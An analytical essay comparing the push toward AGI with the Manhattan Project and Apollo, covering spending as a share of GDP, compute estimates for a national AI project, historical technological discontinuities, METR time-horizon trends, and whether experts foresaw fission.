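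The United States responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It lasted a decade and, according to Levin and Maas, cost roughly $100 million a year. They regard its goal as what is now called AGI, and conclude that DARPA wrongly believed this was already within reach of a crash programme. They add that such mistakes may well happen again, but that even if nine out of ten crash programmes were premature, the tenth would be worth preparing for.

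These failures do not show what a Manhattan-scale budget would have achieved. The American economy was then worth about $4 trillion a year, so DARPA was spending roughly 0.0025 per cent of GDP, less than a hundredth of the Manhattan Project's share. But more money would probably not have saved either programme. Both relied heavily on hand-written rules and logic, an approach that did not lead to general intelligence. The neural networks that have since succeeded need far more computing power than any budget could have bought in 1983. The two programmes do show that capable officials, advised by leading researchers, can mistake a research problem for an engineering one.

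### Is AI on the runway in 2026?

Levin and Maas wanted a way to avoid that mistake, and proposed six signals that a runway was near:

- researchers have a list of sub-problems whose solutions would add up to AGI;
- they can estimate how performance rises with compute, data and other inputs, which Levin and Maas call a production function;
- progress depends mainly on equipment that money can buy, and less on individual discoveries;
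- there are several alternative approaches to each likely bottleneck;
- teams can test ideas quickly;
- companies and governments with inside knowledge behave as if AGI were within reach.

Investment behaviour has changed the most. In 2020 Levin and Maas pointed out that no AI laboratory had secured multibillion-dollar annual funding, although five technology companies each had research budgets above $10 billion. Microsoft had promised OpenAI $1 billion, spread over several years. If anyone could have convincingly argued that AGI was within sprinting distance, they reasoned, Silicon Valley would have been investing far more. Now Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together expect to make $720–740 billion of capital investments in 2026 alone, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). By Levin and Maas's reasoning, one of their main pieces of evidence that AGI was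 not within sprinting distance now counts in favour of the idea that it is.

It is less clear how strongly this counts, because the companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to build. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, and that Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence in either Amazon's or Google's latest results. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise about 2.7 times for the investment to break even, which by itself would add some five percentage points to American GDP by 2030. That is a very large effect, but it falls well short of AGI, so investors can justify the present spending without expecting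 AGI.

The spending clearly shows that progress depends on equipment. The case for a production function is also much better than it was. According to AI News, a White House paper finds that the compute used to train models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete has doubled every seven months for six years. Together, these trends imply that compute slightly more than doubles each time task length doubles. A planner could not count on more compute alone to lengthen tasks at that rate, because algorithms and training data also improved over those years and we do not know how much each contributed. Still, nobody could have worked out even this crude relation for the programmes of the 1980s.

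Testing is quick for small changes to software but slow for the largest models. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) note that developers must run smaller trials before scaling up a model, to reduce the risk of failure. They suspect this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected.

AI companies take different approaches to chips, with Alphabet and Amazon designing their own and others buying from Nvidia, but their research varies less. The leading developers all train very large neural networks on enormous amounts of data, so if that method has a limit, they may all reach it at about the same time. The Manhattan Project had a uranium bomb to fall back on if implosion failed, but it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for AI.

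The list of sub-problems remains the weakest point. Researchers can name abilities that are missing or unreliable in current systems, but they do not agree on a set that would add up to AGI. They do not even agree on exactly what would count as AGI, whereas everyone at Los Alamos knew what a successful test would look like.

Levin and Maas were probably too quick to doubt that AI was already on a runway in 2020. Companies have since multiplied their spending on much the same family of methods, and the systems have improved remarkably fast, as one would expect of a problem with a large surface area. We cannot yet tell whether this runway leads all the way to AGI or whether some discovery is still missing. The signals that track money have moved much further than those that track understanding, which is what DARPA lacked.

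### Private spending beside the bomb and Apollo

Levin and Maas's assumption that a sprint would be "effectively beyond the means of the private sector" has failed. The four companies' $720 billion to $740 billion is about 2.3 per cent of the $31.5 trillion that Wachter and Wachter project for American GDP in 2026, and nearly six times the bomb's share in 1944. GDP may turn out higher, since it grew at an annual rate of 6.2 per cent in current dollars in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), but even $33 trillion would lower the companies' share only to about 2.2 per cent. Amazon alone plans to spend about $220 billion, or 0.7 per cent of GDP, and Meta, the smallest spender of the four, is slightly above 0.4 per cent.

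The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion at the time, and around 400,000 people worked on it at its height, most of them for contractors. Levin and Maas put its peak share of GDP at 0.4 per cent. Berg and Ho use 0.8 per cent, but that covers all of NASA, which was also launching satellites and planetary probes. Someone who wants a large precedent for an AI project can therefore make Apollo look twice as big by citing the NASA figure, even though that figure is accurate.

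| Effort | Share of US GDP | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1944 | 0.4% | Construction and operation of the whole project |
| Apollo, peak year | 0.4% | The Moon programme |
| NASA, peak of the Apollo years | 0.8% | The whole agency |
| AI infrastructure, early 2026 | 0.8% | Investment inside the United States |
| Four technology companies, 2026 | about 2.3% | All their capital spending, worldwide |

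The 2.3 per cent overstates the American AI effort because it includes data centres that the companies build abroad, as well as things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) provides a better comparison. It adds up American spending on data centre construction, networking equipment and computers, but counts only the computer spending above its earlier trend. The total was about 0.8 per cent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, still twice the peak share spent on the bomb. The share has probably risen since, because the four companies spent 22 per cent more in the third quarter than in the second.

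On the other hand, capital spending leaves out salaries and electricity, whereas the Manhattan Project's total includes the cost of running its plants. The larger difference is that the Army spent its money on a single weapon, while the companies divide theirs among competing projects. They also use much of their hardware to answer customers' requests, but nobody outside the Manhattan Project had any use for enriched uranium. So the comparison shows that the American economy can afford AI spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but not that it already has a single project of that kind.

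The same distinction helps in judging an influential forecast from 2020. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, assumed from past megaprojects that no one would ever spend more than 1 per cent of GDP on the computing time to train one transformative model. The companies' spending has passed that level without breaking her limit, because a training run uses up only a small part of the chips' life. Suppose a project bought $730 billion worth of data centres over three years and used all of them for 100 days. If the servers last six years, as Alphabet expects, the run would use up about $33 billion of their value, or 0.1 per cent of GDP.

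The megaprojects have proved a poor guide to the limit on total investment in AI, though. They had no customers, so their size depended on what a legislature would tolerate. Companies that expect revenue can invest more. Telecommunications investment, for example, reached about 1.5 per cent of GDP in the late 1990s.

### What a national project could buy

Berg and Ho calculated in July 2025 what the United States could achieve by pooling its AI resources and spending the same share of GDP as NASA at its peak, about $244 billion a year for three years. Their measure is the number of arithmetic operations in a single training run. They assume that 80 per cent of the money goes on hardware, that a dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second in the first year, and that this improves by 30 per cent annually. The three years' purchases then deliver

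0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²² operations per second.

A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds. In practice chips achieve only about 40 per cent of their rated speed, but developers can double the rate by using less precise arithmetic. The result is

1.7 × 10²² × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations,

more than 5,000 times the compute that went into GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. At the Manhattan Project's 0.4 per cent of GDP, the answer would be half as large. As a check, Berg and Ho also extrapolated Nvidia's sales to American customers and arrived at 3 × 10²⁹. They settled on 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the existing trend.

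Berg and Ho concluded that a crash programme would run short of chips before it ran short of power. They estimated that 27 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Very large power stations have usually taken about five years to build, but companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could claim that capacity under the Defense Production Act, which allows it to put its own orders first. The Manhattan Project had a similar priority rating for scarce materials.

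They acknowledge that the estimate leaves out a lot. A project of this size would drive up the price of chips, and a war over Taiwan, which might be what prompts the project, could cut off the supply. The calculation also covers only compute, so we can't tell from it whether a model with 5,000 times the compute of GPT-4 would be AGI.

### What could a state still add?

The four companies now spend about three times as much in a year as the government Berg and Ho imagined would, so a state that only matched the budgets of the 1940s or 1960s would no longer make much difference. It could still pay for approaches that no company expects to profit from, as Groves did, and keep the work going if investors pulled back. Over the past twelve months the companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after they pay for operations and investment, has fallen by 70 per cent to about $62 billion, according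 to Fitzgerald. Alphabet's shares lost almost 13 per cent of their value in a day after its October results. However, an August 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's collection *AI data centers* found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

The present obstacles are mostly physical. Microsoft spent less than analysts expected in the third quarter partly because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to AI chips, as an increasingly binding constraint. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of it. The US government could give an American project priority, but this would mainly take memory from other buyers, and new factories take years to build. It could do more about electricity and building permits, which are domestic matters.

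A state could also make rivals work together. Berg and Ho estimate that merging the country's AI compute would give the largest project four or five times as much as before, and bring forward the growth of training runs by about a year even with no extra money. The companies would have to stop using most of those chips to serve customers, and would lose an enormous amount of revenue. Their researchers could also share results, as the British and Americans did. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the Americans would have had a bomb during the war without British help. Rival laboratories today may be unknowingly repeating one another's failed experiments. Whether these gains would justify a government takeover also depends on safety and on how other countries would respond.

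Talent would be harder to increase than compute. The companies already employ many of the best researchers, so a national project would mostly move them from one employer to another. It could also do little to speed up experiments that have to happen in sequence. If AGI is mainly a matter of scale, a crash programme begun now would therefore plausibly save a year or two. It could save decades only in a situation like that of 1940, when the science was nearly ready but hardly anyone was paying for the engineering. AI companies have already been paying for the engineering for several years.

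## Do powerful technologies arrive in sudden jumps?

A crash programme speeds up progress along an existing trend, but the atomic bomb broke from the trend in explosive power. In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, Katja Grace (2015) writes that nobody in 1940 had made an explosive even twice as powerful as TNT, and that by 1945 the best one was 4,500 times as powerful. If AI could make a similar jump, its recent rate of progress would be a poor guide to when it will become transformative. Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts therefore tried to find out how often technologies have made such jumps.

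### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts calls a leap of this kind a discontinuity and measures it in years of progress at the earlier rate. In an example from its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a technology's record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new device now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

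The researchers counted jumps of at least ten years as moderate and jumps of at least a hundred as large. They called a jump "robust" only if, in their judgement, it clearly departed from an established trend. If the earlier data were sparse or erratic, nobody could have confidently predicted the next point, so a surprising one meant little.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported on 37 trends, although the project's own summary counts 38. Ten events were robust jumps of more than a century, and five were robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 departed from the best guess by at least ten years, but the trends behind them were too unclear to make much of it. These are the ten large ones:

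| Event | Measure | Years ahead of the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
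| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | over 100 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| Ceramic superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

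The list of jumps is odd. It includes the Paris Gun, a poor weapon that shelled Paris from 75 miles away and that Germany built mainly to frighten people, but it omits several inventions that changed the world. Penicillin produced no jump in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling fast, and Eli Whitney's cotton gin produced at most a moderate jump, based on doubtful data. Trends in product features, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps each if the unclear ones are included, compared with 0.7 for all other trends.

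Some of the jumps came from steady progress that had not yet shown up in the records. Aeroplanes improved every year after 1903, but they could not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they had the range to cross it. When two British airmen flew across in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace points out that someone following the range and speed of aircraft, or later of rockets, could have predicted the jump.

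### Seven thousand years of explosives

The bomb is the largest jump in the table. Around the year 800, gunpowder had roughly half the power of the same weight of TNT, and by the early 1940s the best explosives had about twice the power. That is two doublings in some 1,100 years, or one every 550 years. The Nagasaki bomb was 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, even counting its casing. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11.1 doublings, which would have taken some 6,100 years at the old rate.

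Grace (2015) gave roughly this figure in her first estimate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* later raised it to about 7,000 years, and still found more than 3,000 when it left gunpowder out. These figures are based on the assumption that explosives improve by a constant percentage each year. If we expected them to improve by a constant amount instead, the bomb would have come more than three million years early.

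The first atomic bombs, however, cost more than conventional explosives per unit of explosive power. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and ammonium nitrate, another common filling for bombs, cost about $5,600 for the same explosive power. An additional Nagasaki-type bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. Spreading the cost of the whole Manhattan Project over the nine bombs built by the end of the 1946 tests raises this to $111,000. By Ord's figures for running costs, the Hiroshima bomb also cost around $100,000 a ton.

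The evidence is thin. The price of the Nagasaki bomb comes from its pilot, who guessed "about $25 million" when an admiral asked him just before take-off. The conventional prices cover only the explosive, not the whole bomb. But if early nuclear weapons had been much cheaper per ton than conventional ones, even figures this rough should show it. Nuclear weapons did become much cheaper later, and AI Impacts very tentatively puts those the United States was planning in 2013 at $400 a ton.

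In *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (2015), Grace explains why she looked at cost. She suggests that progress is smoother on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for improvements and usually find plenty of small ones. But she also saw that the bomb might be an exception, because a nuclear attack needs one aeroplane while a conventional attack of the same power needs a great many, and aeroplanes and their crews cost far more than explosives. The cost of destroying a city may therefore have fallen abruptly even though the cost per ton did not.

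Critics of this approach object that cost per ton was picked to make the jump disappear, and that nobody before the war would have thought of plotting it. They argue that the world changed in 1945 because such a weapon was possible at all, and that a physicist who compared the masses of uranium and its fission products could have learned more about the bomb's power than anyone extending a line through the history of explosives. They add that some measure will show smooth progress behind any invention, so finding one explains nothing.

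The bomb mattered because a government now had to stop every bomber to defend its cities. AI Impacts reports this jump in power alongside the cost figures. Choosing the measure freely can also create jumps. The transatlantic telegraph of 1858 took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The second-largest jump in the table therefore exists only for short messages. The best protection is to choose the measure before looking at the data, based on the decision it will inform.

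### The ship that was 400 years early, or 11

Even once the measure is chosen, whether a technology counts as a sudden jump depends on the curve used to describe earlier progress. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Eastern* was about six times as large by volume as any other ship of its day. There is no long record of the size of ships in general, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares it with the Royal Navy's largest warships. If the size of those warships was growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of the trend by cargo capacity and 407 years ahead by weight.

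The warships were growing faster than that, and a hyperbola fits them better. If we divide 1 by the cube of each record tonnage, the results lie roughly on a straight line that reaches zero in about 1869, when the fitted tonnage becomes infinite. So a ship of any size launched in 1858 could be at most 11 years ahead of the curve. The same calculation by weight gives 13 years.

The hyperbola fits the past well but was useless as a forecast. No one built a ship longer than the *Great Eastern* until 1899, and the *Great Eastern* lost money for years because it never filled its holds. Measured against the exponential curve, the warships' history contains eleven jumps in tonnage. A discontinuity is the difference between what happened and what the analyst expected, so it can reflect the expectation as much as the ship.

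### Why explosives jumped

Grace attributes the jump to the atomic bomb to a gap in nature between chemical and nuclear energy. In *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015), she lists 4.6 megajoules in a kilogram of TNT and about 80 million in a kilogram of uranium. The poorest nuclear fuel on her list has more than a thousand times the energy per kilogram of the richest chemical one, with nothing in between.

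The energy gap explains the size of the jump, but such a gap need not produce a jump, because the first version of a new technology usually falls well short of its potential. Jet-propelled cars could in principle go far faster than cars with piston engines, but the first ones to break the land speed record did not break it by much. A nuclear weapon has no equally weak first version because it needs a critical mass to explode at all, which helps explain why the jump came in one step.

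People who compare AI with the bomb often have a different jump in mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has compared an AI that improves itself to a pile of uranium. As you add material, little happens until the pile becomes critical, and then the reaction grows too fast for the people who built it to control. Grace points out that this describes what happens inside a single pile, while the 7,000-year figure describes the history of a technology. Explosives jumped because they changed to a new source of energy, which has "no obvious analog in AI", so someone who confuses the two may wrongly conclude that AI research is likely to jump too.

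The lack of an obvious parallel in 2015 is weak evidence, since nobody in 1937 could have pointed to fission either. Physicists at least knew how much energy the nucleus held, while AI researchers have no comparable figure for how far today's systems are from their limits. The argument does show that the bomb's 7,000-year jump is not in itself a reason to expect a leap in AI.

### What the survey can say about AI

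AI Impacts found a large, robust jump in 32 per cent of the trends it studied. The researchers were looking for jumps, starting from about ninety suggestions, some of which they had paid for with a bounty, and favouring the promising ones. The figure is therefore not an estimate of the chance of a jump in AI, and the researchers describe it as a "loose upper bound" on how common jumps are in similar trends.

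In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to remove this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that was not compiled with jumps in mind. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity and another 13 might have had one. Twelve, or 24 per cent, were big. He assumed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves four, or 8 per cent. Although his sample is fairer, his measurements are rougher because he mostly relied on each technology's Wikipedia article and his own judgement. For AI he raised the figure to about 30 per cent, but admitted that he had no principled way to do so.

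So large jumps are uncommon, but they happen often enough that a forecaster should not rule one out for AI. The survey can't give a more exact probability, for the same reasons that Davidson's reference classes were hard to choose. Neither of its two AI trends showed a jump of ten years. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend, and chess programs improved so smoothly that a point four years ahead stands out.

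A sudden increase in spending would not produce a large jump by this standard either. A commenter on Sempere's post imagined a secret American project that had spent $1 trillion when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. Compute was growing so fast that the project would have been just under four years ahead. The national project that Berg and Ho imagined would have been about two years ahead.

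### Has AI progress been smooth?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can do. It determines length by timing skilled people on the tasks, which are mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's time horizon as the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. The system usually works several times faster than the person.

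METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-4's horizon at about three and a half minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, at 320 minutes. The horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. Progress sped up without a dramatic break. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that one might have expected much larger training runs to produce an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5 had reached a little over two hours, and he saw no very large jumps.

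AI Impacts' ten-year threshold is far too high to be useful here. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 196 days, it grows by a factor of about 400,000 in ten years. Opus 4.5 could complete five-hour tasks, so a successor would have had to complete tasks that take a person about a thousand working years to count as even a moderate discontinuity. A jump worth one or two years of recent progress could matter enormously and would not appear in a survey like Grace's.

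Task length is a questionable measure of AI ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Since recent models have been making the harder gain, their underlying ability may have accelerated more than the published trend suggests. The estimated doubling time is otherwise fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, although individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of about two.

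*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested more formally whether progress had sped up. It fitted eight kinds of curve, including a hyperbola, to the earlier part of four data sets and checked how well each curve predicted the later models. The data sets were METR's horizons, a mathematics index, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Progress had sped up on all but WeirdML. The best description was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for the "reasoning" models that arrived in late 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. The second line starts with a jump and then rises two to three times as fast as the first.

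This resembles a pattern in Grace's survey. Fifteen of her trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. But several other accelerating curves fitted Epoch AI's data nearly as well, so the resemblance is tentative. The speed-up may also be limited to certain kinds of task. Computers can check answers in programming and mathematics, which makes those subjects easy to train on, and WeirdML, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

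METR tried to look beyond checkable tasks in its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them to be useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Using the time horizon to measure progress towards AGI means assuming that these weaker abilities will improve as the stronger ones have.

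The newest scores are higher than even the faster trend would predict. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 174 on the capabilities index, up from the previous record of 169, but they caution that this is "just one data point". In an October issue of the same newsletter, Stewart (2026) reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than that of any earlier transformative technology. With the atomic bomb, by contrast, explosive power jumped first and became cheap only later.

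If AI does jump, the most likely cause is AI that speeds up AI research, as in Yudkowsky's comparison. In November 2026 METR published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises it as finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

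A doubled rate speeds up the trend but does not yet amount to a chain reaction. A pile of uranium becomes critical when each fission causes, on average, at least one more. AI would reach the equivalent point if each improvement sped up research enough to bring the next one sooner, even with no additional chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the new evidence makes such a chain reaction moderately more likely. He takes a twofold speed-up without a compute shortage as evidence against the view that experiments were already the bottleneck, but thinks they could plausibly become one as AI takes over more of the research.

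## Would outsiders see it coming?

METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating is based largely on evidence the public cannot see. If AI began to drive its own development, people outside the leading companies might learn of it late. How late depends on whether experts can foresee a technology, and on whether rivals and the public can tell that someone is building it.

Many people who knew that an atomic bomb was possible did not know that one was being built. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a study of how people reacted to the discovery, concludes that any literate person in 1939 could have known that atomic bombs were conceivable. That May, William Laurence wrote in the New York Times that a tiny amount of uranium-235 could blow a hole 100 miles across. Six years later, most of the public learned from the news about Hiroshima that the American government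 had built a bomb.

### The argument that there will be no alarm

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room slowly filling with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. A student alone reacted 75 per cent of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people fail to react because they are afraid of looking foolish. In his view, smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but an alarm lets people leave without embarrassment because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

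Yudkowsky argues that AGI will have no such alarm. Impressive results may suggest that it is near, but experts will always be able to dispute them. When a computer does something that seemed to require general intelligence, either AI has advanced or the task was easier than people thought. He thinks that Deep Blue's victory over the world chess champion in 1997 mostly taught us that chess was easier than it looked. AlphaGo, which beat leading players of the board game Go, seemed to him to show more general progress.

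Yudkowsky also thinks that experts judge how far off AGI is by how hard their work feels with today's tools, even though those tools improve quickly. He adds that the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, and most experts are not among them. He concludes that anyone who plans to start work on AI safety once AGI is clearly close is waiting for a signal that will never come. He borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that if we knew aliens would land in thirty years, we would start preparing today.

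As evidence, he cites inventors who were themselves surprised. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. His other main examples come from nuclear physics.

### What Rutherford and Fermi said

Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a scientific meeting in September 1933 that anyone who thought we could use atomic energy was "talking moonshine". He had in mind experiments like those in his own laboratory, where physicists fired protons at lithium. Each nucleus they split released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. If each proton carried a million electron volts, the physicists put in about six million times as much energy as they got out. Yudkowsky describes Rutherford's remark as a dismissal of energy from fission, but nobody discovered fission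 until 1938.

As Badash and colleagues report, Rutherford also limited his claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge". The journal Nature omitted these qualifications from its summary of the speech. Backreaction's *Advent calendar 23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, calls the remark "perfectly reasonable" in context. In January 1936 Rutherford said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could find an efficient way to produce them in quantity. He was right about protons, and he had some idea of what might change his conclusion. But a listener who took "moonshine" as a forecast for the next ten years would have made the mistake Yudkowsky warns about.

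The evidence about Enrico Fermi is weaker. Yudkowsky writes that in 1939 Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he achieved one. The figure comes from Szilárd's recollections. Around the start of February 1939, Szilárd sent word to Fermi that fission research should be kept secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked him why, Fermi said a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, by which he meant 10 per cent. Rabi answered that 10 per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still use the story in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

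Rabi was right about the need for precautions, but Fermi's number may have been reasonable. Physicists had known about fission for only a few weeks, and nobody had yet measured whether it released neutrons. Fermi also changed his mind quickly. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reports that a press release of 24 February quoted him as saying that a chain reaction was certainly a possibility. By the middle of March his group had found about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the official American history published in 1945, reports that he told US Navy officials that month about a possible explosive reaction, but warned that the data might be too poor for accurate predictions.

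Yudkowsky also believes Fermi said in 1940 that nuclear power was fifty years off, but he did not keep the citation. The official history supports his case better, since it records that physicists in the summer of 1940 still could not tell whether they would ever obtain a chain reaction. Fermi's reactor produced one less than two and a half years later.

### Before and after fission

For decades before 1939, some scientists confidently predicted that atomic energy could be released and others that its use was far off, and the predictions did not become more accurate as the discovery approached. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth a storehouse of explosives that might need only a suitable detonator. In 1924 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected people to reach the Moon before they could use atomic energy. Joliot-Curie predicted explosive chain reactions when he accepted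 his Nobel Prize in December 1935. A month later Niels Bohr said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the practical use of nuclear energy seemed.

Very few people thought of the mechanism that eventually worked, a self-sustaining neutron reaction. Ord counts only Szilárd and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau before fission was discovered. John Dunning of Columbia University may have been a third. He wrote in his notebook in January 1939 that he had been considering such a reaction since 1932–35, but his own group had just confirmed fission, and it would have been easy to overrate an old idea. The chemist Ida Noddack had suggested in 1934 that neutrons might be splitting uranium, but she offered no proof and had little influence.

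Even Szilárd gave up on the chain reaction. In late December 1938, after failing to find an element that could sustain one, he asked the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the idea. A few weeks later he heard about fission and cabled London to ignore his letter.

Several physicists saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of hearing about fission. Oppenheimer first presented a supposed proof that fission was impossible. A few hours later he saw the evidence on an oscilloscope, and soon he was talking about bombs. Otto Frisch, who had helped explain fission, had not thought of a chain reaction. When a colleague suggested one, he objected that uranium deposits would not exist if uranium could sustain it. A year later he and Peierls wrote their memorandum on the bomb.

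Governments reacted soon afterwards. On 26 April 1939, four days after the French team published its estimate of the neutrons released per fission, a British minister asked officials to obtain all the Belgian uranium they could. The German authorities held their secret meeting three days later.

Fission therefore worked rather like a fire alarm, in that physicists in several countries agreed that it mattered and a few governments acted. But the experts did not agree on how soon it would matter. Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, thought that nobody could make a bomb, and the French team expected nuclear power well before a weapon. The experts had more than six years' warning that a bomb might be possible, but no reliable warning of when. That supports Yudkowsky's doubts about dates, but it is also evidence that experts can agree on something useful in advance,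 because a warning without a date is enough to justify starting safety research.

### Did Yudkowsky pick his cases?

All of Yudkowsky's historical examples are surprises. He does not compare them with technologies that arrived roughly when experts expected, or with ones that experts expected soon but that took decades. A fair sample would include Apollo, which met its deadline, and the MAUD committee's forecast of a bomb in two years, which was off by only a factor of two. Yudkowsky accepts that people who said "decades" were often right, but he argues that not knowing how to build something feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two. His examples show that even the best experts can be surprised, but not how often they are.

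A reader of the essay on LessWrong pointed out that being surprised need not even be a mistake. Suppose you roll a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. On average you will need 20 more rolls, and this is still the right answer just before the 1 appears. But you should also give a chance of

1 − (19/20)² = 9.75 per cent

to a 1 within the next two rolls. Research is less random than a die, since results accumulate, but the example shows why a single expected date is a poor guide to when to prepare. A physicist in 1938 could reasonably have expected atomic energy to take decades and still have thought that there was a real chance of a breakthrough the following year.

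AI researchers have been similarly unsure. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel who thought AGI was far off to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said AI would not reach 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored 50 to 60 per cent. The forecast held only narrowly, as language models reached about 90 per cent in 2019.

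Yudkowsky also cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 352 researchers who had presented at two leading AI conferences. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answer gave this an even chance within 44 years. It asked others the same question about every occupation, and their answer was 121 years. The gap shows that these were not settled opinions. Yudkowsky thinks the researchers were saying what sounded respectable. One commenter suggested instead that the second group, having first given dates for a series of individual occupations, may have felt obliged to give a later date for all occupations together.

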